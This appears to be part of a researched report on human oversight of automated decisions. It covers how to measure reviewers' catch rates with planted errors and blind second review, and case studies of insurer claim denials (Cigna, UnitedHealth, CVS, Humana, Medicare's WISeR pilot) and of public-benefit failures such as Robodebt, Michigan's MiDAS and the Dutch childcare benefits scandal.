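If reviewers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A manager should therefore not reward one team for catching 32 of 50 errors and discipline another for catching 28. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about seven points.

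The organization also has to include correct recommendations to measure false overrides, where reviewers wrongly change a correct recommendation. False overrides are rarer, so measuring them takes more cases. If reviewers make none in 50 correct recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, review improves accuracy only when the false override rate is below 0.4%. Showing that with confidence would take roughly 750 correct recommendations with no false overrides.

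The planted errors must resemble real ones. If a file plainly describes a pregnant woman, reviewers will easily catch a recommendation to refuse a pregnancy scan because the patient is a man. A missing test result on page 40 is much harder to catch. People also tend to miss rare things, so reviewers will probably catch a higher share of errors in a test where one file in five contains them than in daily work where one in 50 does. It helps to spread the planted errors over several months and to tell reviewers that tests occur, but not when.

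A planted refusal must also have no chance of reaching a real person. Using altered copies of closed cases, with outgoing letters switched off, is safer than putting a false recommendation on a live claim and relying on someone to remove it later.

A blind second review finds errors that nobody planted. A second reviewer decides a random sample of finished cases using the original records, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a panel determines the right answer. The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the software, because those cases contain the software's errors that the first reviewer missed.

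Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 refusals and its reviewers overturn 300 of them, an override rate of 3%. A panel checks all 300 and confirms that 250 should have been overturned. The insurer also sends 400 of the other 9,700 cases for blind review and finds that 24, or 6%, were wrongful refusals. That rate suggests that reviewers missed about 582 errors across the 9,700 cases.

The insurer can now estimate all three numbers in the accuracy condition. About 832 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong (250 + 582), an error rate of 8.3%. Reviewers caught 250 of those, a catch rate of 30%. They also wrongly overrode 50 of the 9,168 correct recommendations, a false override rate of about 0.5%. The review improved accuracy, but an estimated 582 people with valid claims still got a refusal that a doctor had checked. Given the sample size, the real number could be from about 360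 to 810.

Even this estimate may be too favorable. If both reviewers make the same mistake, perhaps because they had the same training, they agree and the case never reaches the panel. Sending the panel a few of the agreed cases would give some idea of how many mistakes the reviewers share.

An organization can test whether reviewers would decide better without a recommendation by choosing at random which cases come with one. Planted errors and second reviews don't show this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses such a trial to study how a risk assessment affects judges' bail decisions. The algorithm decided no cases alone in that trial, which made it harder to estimate how it would have done without the judges. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a trial in Utah to set out a way to compare people deciding alone, people deciding with a recommendation, and the algorithm deciding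 alone.

Trials like these can also have missing outcomes. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases that person. Similarly, an insurer can see how patients fared after the treatments it paid for, but it may never learn what happened to patients it refused. A study that relies only on the insurer's data can therefore make a strict system look more accurate than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by following up a random sample of refused patients, including those who never appealed.

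## Human review of health insurance claims in practice

Managers in a claims department decide how long people have for each case, which researchers decided in the experiments, as well as how many doctors to employ and what to measure them on. Journalists, patients' lawyers and Senate investigators have obtained internal records on how some of the largest US health insurers make these choices. The companies dispute the main accusations, and the two leading lawsuits were still at the evidence-gathering stage in late summer 2026.

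### Cigna's batches of refusals

In the fall of 2021, a Maryland doctor named Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". The refusal letter was signed by a Cigna medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same medical director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

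Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software compares the procedure code on a claim with the diagnosis code and, if they don't match, sends the claim to a medical director for refusal. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

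None of this requires AI. As described, PxDx is fixed-rule software.

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

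Cigna's own estimates for one test show why the lack of review mattered financially. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test. If a proper review had cost even $200, Cigna would have lost money on each refusal.

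Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who read the files would have handled fewer cases than colleagues who didn't. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

When Van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had discovered the deficiency through the test. An independent reviewer ruled in Van Terheyden's favor seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had given a reason specific to his case, so more individual attention didn't guarantee a sensible decision.

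Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, and told Healthcare Dive that other insurers use similar reviews. The same list could both speed up approvals and produce batches of refusals, so Cigna's stated purpose doesn't show how its doctors handled the refusals. But ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, and not all of the 300,000 refusals were errors. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

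### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the federal law on employers' health plans.

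Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. He let some of the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was needed.

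In ruling on the motion to dismiss, Drozd assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. The surviving claims covered three of the six plaintiffs. One of the three dropped out on August 12, 2026, under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated August 24, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses would testify once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

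### nH Predict and the seventeenth day

Reviewers who handle cases one at a time can also come under pressure. After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient may leave the hospital for post-acute care, such as nursing and physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The company naviHealth manages post-acute care for several Medicare Advantage insurers, using a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need to stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, acquired naviHealth in 2020.

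The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) includes a 2019 case in which the tool appears to have projected 16.6 days of care for a patient, based on the experience of "similar patients". The patient's attorney said that naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. If similar patients' stays were spread evenly around the prediction, about half of those patients would have needed longer.

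Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a 16.6-day stay, 1% is about four hours. A case manager who saw that a patient still couldn't climb the stairs at home might have had the authority to recommend more time, but would have missed the target. The Senate investigators relied on STAT's reporting for the 1% target, so it is less well documented than the Cigna figures.

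In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgment and knew that it was often wrong. They also claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that UnitedHealth kept using the tool because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need. It says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and that the company bases them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Notes in a 2022 presentation described a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told Senate investigators that the notes were wrong if they suggested the tool decided admissions.

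Software could have determined many of the refusals, as the patients claim, even if UnitedHealth is right that it never issued one. If employees are judged by how closely they follow the software's predictions, those predictions can affect the result even though the software makes no formal decision.

### What the Minnesota court has decided

The February 2025 ruling that let the patients bypass Medicare's appeals process also narrowed the case. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), federal Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims, but the patients can argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own plan documents. According to the patients, those documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

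On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce many kinds of internal records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These include records on whether the company designed the AI tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order helps the patients look for evidence but does not decide whether their allegations are true. The court later allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1.

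Both lawsuits have continued partly because of what the insurers had written about human review. When an insurer tells customers that a clinician will decide their claims, it gives them a commitment they can try to enforce, even where no law defines how much review the clinician must do.

### The Medicare Advantage rule on individual circumstances

A 2023 federal rule restricts how Medicare Advantage insurers can use a prediction like 16.6 days. For coverage from 2024, plans must follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, and can use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary. They can refuse a type of post-acute care only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting, so a plan can't send a patient home merely because home visits cost less.

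CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that an algorithm can "assist" in predicting how long a patient will need care, but the insurer must base its decision on "the individual patient's circumstances". On day 17, a reviewer has to consider whether this patient still needs skilled care, and can't determine that from the average for similar patients.

The Senate investigators objected that CMS had not explained how to stop the prediction from influencing the reviewer. The objection is reasonable given the evidence on automation bias. CMS could have required reviewers to record their own assessment before seeing the prediction. CMS also declined requests to make insurers report which AI tools they had used and who took part in each decision, because it thought the effort would outweigh the benefit. Without such records, an outside auditor would find it hard to tell whether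 a reviewer assessed the patient or copied the prediction.

### Refusals at three large insurers

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The three companies together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The table shows the share of requests for admission that each company initially refused. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions.

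| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 | 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 | 2022 | Long-term acute care, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 71.4% | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 48.1% | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold. The increase was not visible in the public figures because the company's denial rate across all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

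The company began moving its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of the arrangement. The investigators did not establish whether software or human discretion caused the increase, though the timing is suspicious. A simple explanation is also less likely because Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017 and its refusal rate for skilled nursing fell slightly.

The results of a test at UnitedHealthcare are similarly ambiguous. In 2021, a company committee learned that a model for sorting requests had sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence "missed in the original review". The software may have helped reviewers find relevant facts, or it may have directed their attention to reasons to refuse. A blind second review of the extra refusals could have shown which was true.

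The financial incentive is clearer at CVS. The company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient facilities. It later tested a model built to maximize approvals, and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be refused. In 2022, CVS put aside a plan to require prior authorization for fewer requests, because it would lose too much of these savings. CVS told the investigators that its software could not issue a final refusal. Its reviewers could see the software's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to look.

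Managers can influence reviewers without software. Humana held training sessions that stressed the high cost of long-term acute care hospitals and suggested ways to explain refusals. The investigators point out that its refusal rate for these hospitals then rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. But the 2020 rate was unusually low because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. From 2019 to 2022, the rate rose only from 57.3% to 61.4%.

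### Recent figures on refusals and appeals

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. The best recent figures for post-acute care come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), who examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles them. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

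| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures cover admission to a facility, so they don't show how often naviHealth was wrong to end a stay, the decision that nH Predict's estimates bear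 on most directly.

UnitedHealthcare received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the company on behalf of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). They asked how many of its reviewers were medical doctors and what it had done to prevent software from unduly influencing clinicians. They also argued that the effect of prior authorization on post-acute care had, if anything, intensified. The evidence for UnitedHealthcare is mixed, as its refusal rate for skilled nursing rose slightly from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, while its rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71.4% to 66%.

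KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that six large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard, non-urgent prior authorization requests in 2025, from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. They reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. The 12% figure doesn't necessarily mean that refusals rose from 7.7% in 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and weights them by membership rather than by number of requests.

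### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In 2024, about four in five appeals against refusals succeeded, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and nobody checked the rest. If every reversal corrected an error and every other refusal was right, the error rate for all refusals would be 9%. If every unappealed refusal was also wrong, it would be 98%. The appeals data alone can't show where the true figure lies between these extremes.

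Patients who appeal are a self-selected group. Many have a doctor who thinks the case is strong and is willing to write a letter, though some people with equally good cases give up. The error rate among people who never appeal could therefore be much lower than among those who do, or it could be similar.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The original request may have lacked a document that the patient later supplied. KFF also suggests that insurers may grant appeals for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can harm the plan's star rating, a public score of its quality. An insurer can also reject an appeal that should have succeeded, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's.

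An insurer could lower its reversal rate without making better decisions overall. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases likely to lead to an appeal, so the company could act earlier. They described the aim as making the correct decision at the start. But if a company took extra care only with patients likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall, while its refusals of other patients would not change.

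A sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong than appeals do. The inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and concluded that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but it would mean about 85,000 wrongful refusals that year. The figure is old and covers many kinds of care, so the rate for skilled nursing today could be quite different.

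The complaint's 90% figure therefore doesn't show that nH Predict was wrong in 90% of cases. Still, a reversal rate of 99.7% is strong evidence that the first review is faulty. Either the reviewers refuse requests without getting the records they need, or the company issues refusals it isn't prepared to defend. This delays patients' post-acute care by an average of five or six days.

An insurer may try again to stop paying for a nursing home stay after a patient wins an appeal. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a group that helps patients with appeals, cites the head of a nursing home chain who had helped residents appeal as many as 12 times to continue their stays and said they won every time. Each decision could have had its own reviewer, and the resident would still have had to appeal again.

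### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR brings prior authorization by private companies to traditional Medicare, which had rarely used it. The program covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, with one company in each state. CMS chose 13 services that it considered vulnerable to waste or misuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, several treatments for back and joint pain, implanted nerve stimulators and devices for incontinence.

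Each company earns a share of the spending that its reviews prevent. This gives it an incentive to reduce spending, though a weaker one than a Medicare Advantage insurer has, because the insurer receives a fixed amount per member and keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, says that a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must make each refusal, and that CMS will audit the companies and can impose financial penalties.

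The early results from Texas suggest that the clinicians do change outcomes. The Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed the initial check. They do not appear to be rubber-stamping its results, but the check also held up many requests that they considered valid. The final approval rate was lower than the 92% of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approved in full in 2024, but higher than the 77% approved under traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, which cover different services.

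Delay is the best-documented problem so far. The companies are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. CMS records obtained by EFF, a digital rights group, show that the companies missed this deadline for a significant number of requests in the first few months and left one unanswered for 83 days. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office uses data from 16 Washington State hospitals and reports that patients were waiting two to four times as long for procedures. These figures may not be typical, because Cantwell opposes the program and the hospitals lose business when it delays treatment. The CMS records are harder to dismiss because they come from the agency running the program. CMS promises in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* to take corrective action where needed to keep decisions timely and accurate.

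*WISeR Model*, by Virtix Health, the company that handles Washington's requests, describes a one-year exemption from requesting approval for providers whose average approval rate is at least 80%. The exemption should shorten the queue and give reviewers more time for the remaining cases. It will also tend to lower the published approval rate, even if reviewers become no stricter, because the providers with the strongest records will no longer be in the data.

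In June 2026, Representative Suzan DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, appeals and waiting times. It also asked about dismissals, in which a company closes a request without approving or refusing it, and the five most common reasons for them. A dismissal over missing paperwork could leave a patient in the same position as Bill Curry, with no refusal for a clinician to sign.

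## Human review of public benefits in practice

Like a health insurer, a benefits agency can wrongly refuse a claim, but it can also demand repayment of money that someone received years ago and take it from their wages or tax refund. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands did this to many thousands of people who owed nothing, or much less than the agency demanded. The table compares these systems with more recent ones.

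| System | Type of software | What people did before the decision took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules and averaging, not AI | Almost nothing in the online phase |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules and averaging, not AI | Nothing in some cases, and in others staff applied the same rules |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Machine learning risk score | Officials examined the flagged files and decided |
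| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Machine learning risk score | Staff investigated the flagged applications |
| Avola, a Dutch city | Fixed rules, not AI | A caseworker decides every application |
| Benefit advances, UK | Machine learning risk score | Staff decide the flagged claims |
| Unemployment appeals, Nevada | Language model | A referee reviews the draft ruling |

The systems without AI are still useful evidence about oversight. Anyone with a payslip could find their errors, so their history shows what can stop people from correcting even an obvious mistake.

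### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these records with the earnings people had reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to prove their report was right. If they didn't, it demanded money back.

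Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and receives benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the tax office records earnings of A$26,000 for the year. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
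|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$200 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,900. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$4,290. The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

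Averaging works for people with steady pay but fails for those who work only part of the year, who are also the most likely to need benefits for the rest of it. Austaxpolicy, an Australian website on tax and welfare, notes that students are particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt. Before the scheme, a mismatch with tax records only prompted a review. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to give details of the payments. In the warehouse worker's case, one answer from the employer would have been enough.

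Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken more than 40 years to review at the old pace. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and the savings depended on using few staff. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters and told officers to direct people to the website. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

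The burden of proof moved to the recipient. Some people had to document earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most later debts would be based on averages that nobody had challenged.

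Replying could also produce a false debt. The website asked people to confirm the employer's name and their total earnings. The warehouse worker could truthfully confirm A$26,000, and the software would then average it. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online phase. The notices didn't explain the calculation.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase. But adding staff would not have been enough. When staff did the work manually in 2015, the department still relied on tax records to claim a debt if the person didn't respond, so an employee who followed the instructions perfectly would have produced the same false debts as the software.

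### Why later reviews didn't stop Robodebt

Some people appealed to a tribunal, which set aside their debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem couldn't easily learn about them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reviewed the whole system in 2017 and concluded that its rules reflected the law. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Ombudsman eventually received their advice, along with a false explanation that the department had since changed the scheme to fix the problem. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues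 during preparation of the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and it did not have enough admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution.

The government stopped claiming debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its top lawyer had advised that averages couldn't prove a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission put at A$1.751 billion in total. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Some people won't get their money until at least mid-2028.

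The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.751 billion, which suggests the larger figure already includes the refunds.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarized the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The commission's recommendations on automation differ from that summary and fit the evidence better, because an outside expert who saw the averaging rule could have objected to it before anyone received a letter.

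### How MiDAS found people guilty of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. Under state law, fraud required that a person cause an overpayment by intentionally misrepresenting or concealing something important. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the system determined that a person had committed fraud.

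MiDAS first compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't say how much it had paid each week, the software spread the total evenly over 13 weeks, which could create the same kind of error that Robodebt made. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $400 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks they received benefits.

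The system then sent the person a questionnaire, by mail or through an online account. Former claimants might have moved or stopped checking the account, and the email alerts didn't mention fraud. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 or 14 days was found to have committed fraud by default. Replying didn't necessarily help, because the software treated some answers, such as "I needed the money", as proof of intent. That answer led to a finding of fraud even if the person had also denied intentionally giving false information.

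The penalty could be four times the overpayment, with interest at 1% a month. If people didn't pay, the system could take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. The agency told one woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380 after she didn't answer a questionnaire. It overturned the fraud finding in 2017.

The agency's contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings were too punitive. Some of that reluctance may have been good judgment about claimants' intent, which the software could not assess.

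### What the 93% and 44% figures show

In the completed review of MiDAS fraud findings, 85% of fully automated findings were wrong (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017), compared with 44% of those in which staff took part. People often cite 93% for the automated findings, but that figure is from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

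| Findings reviewed | Number of cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, partial review, December 2016 | Part of the total | 93% |
| Fully automated, completed review, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff took part, partial review, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff took part, completed review, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association. That is 70% of the cases in the completed review, which excluded 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals.

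The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't establish that staff prevented about half of the errors. Nobody assigned cases to staff or software at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply. If a larger share of the automated findings were of this kind, their reversal rate would be higher even if staff judged the other cases no better than the software did.

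A reversal also didn't mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalty of up to four times the overpayment was therefore wrong, but the software had often identified the overpayment correctly.

The figures may also understate what staff achieved, because they cover only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. The 44% excludes cases in which an employee reviewed a flagged person and correctly cleared them. To measure the catch rate, the agency would also have needed records of the people staff cleared.

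Staff counted as having taken part in a case whether they investigated it or only typed in a reply that had arrived on paper. In one man's case, an employee entered answers he had given two years earlier and opened the investigation, and the system closed it about four hours later. Another employee swore that she had decided the case herself. The definition of a fully automated case also varied. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have been automated under one lawsuit's definition, but its own final review classed almost two thirds of the cases it covered as automated.

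The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases involving staff to averaged wages. Without those reversals, the share reversed in the partial review would fall from 47.5% to about 13%. Staff used the same decision trees as the software, so they repeated its main error. More time for each case would have helped little unless they could also reject the average and ask for weekly wages.

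Michigan stopped automating fraud decisions in August 2015 and now leaves them to trained staff. After the reviews, it set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). It received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). In another case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 for supervisors at the state's unemployment agency because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

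### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit that covered much of the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had received a high score. They therefore did not know what to look for, and a high score could lead them to mistake an ordinary gap in the paperwork for fraud.

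Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. As the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €9,000 and was €200 short on its own contribution could therefore have to repay all €9,000. An official might see that the mistake was trivial and still believe that the law required full repayment. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long.

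Parents also lacked information. The authority sent letters asking for more evidence without making clear what was missing, and some families who went to court found that it had not supplied their complete file. It also labeled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from repaying in affordable installments. Families lost their savings and homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognized tens of thousands of parents as victims.

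The risk model was only part of the cause. Many of the best-known cases began with investigations of childminding agencies, in which officials treated all of an agency's clients as suspects. The scandal is therefore weak evidence about how many errors the model caused, but much stronger evidence that a human decision offers little protection if the official can't see the reason for a flag, assumes that the person is cheating and has no power to set a penalty in proportion to the mistake.

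### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for staff to investigate. The city left out nationality and gender, used a type of model that could show how each factor affected the score, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the results in 2025.

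An early version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. It did not use nationality, but other facts about a person can stand in for it. The developers reduced the bias in tests by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. When they tried the model on real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding those that needed investigation, so the city dropped it.

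The pilot is a good example of oversight because the city compared the model with its caseworkers and was willing to stop. A test on old data alone would have missed the new bias, and investigators checking one file at a time would probably have missed it too.

Green recommends something similar to what Amsterdam did. After surveying 41 policies on human oversight, he proposed that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and get public approval before using it. Robodebt suggests that public review depends on officials providing accurate information. In that case, the Australian Ombudsman received false information about the most important question.

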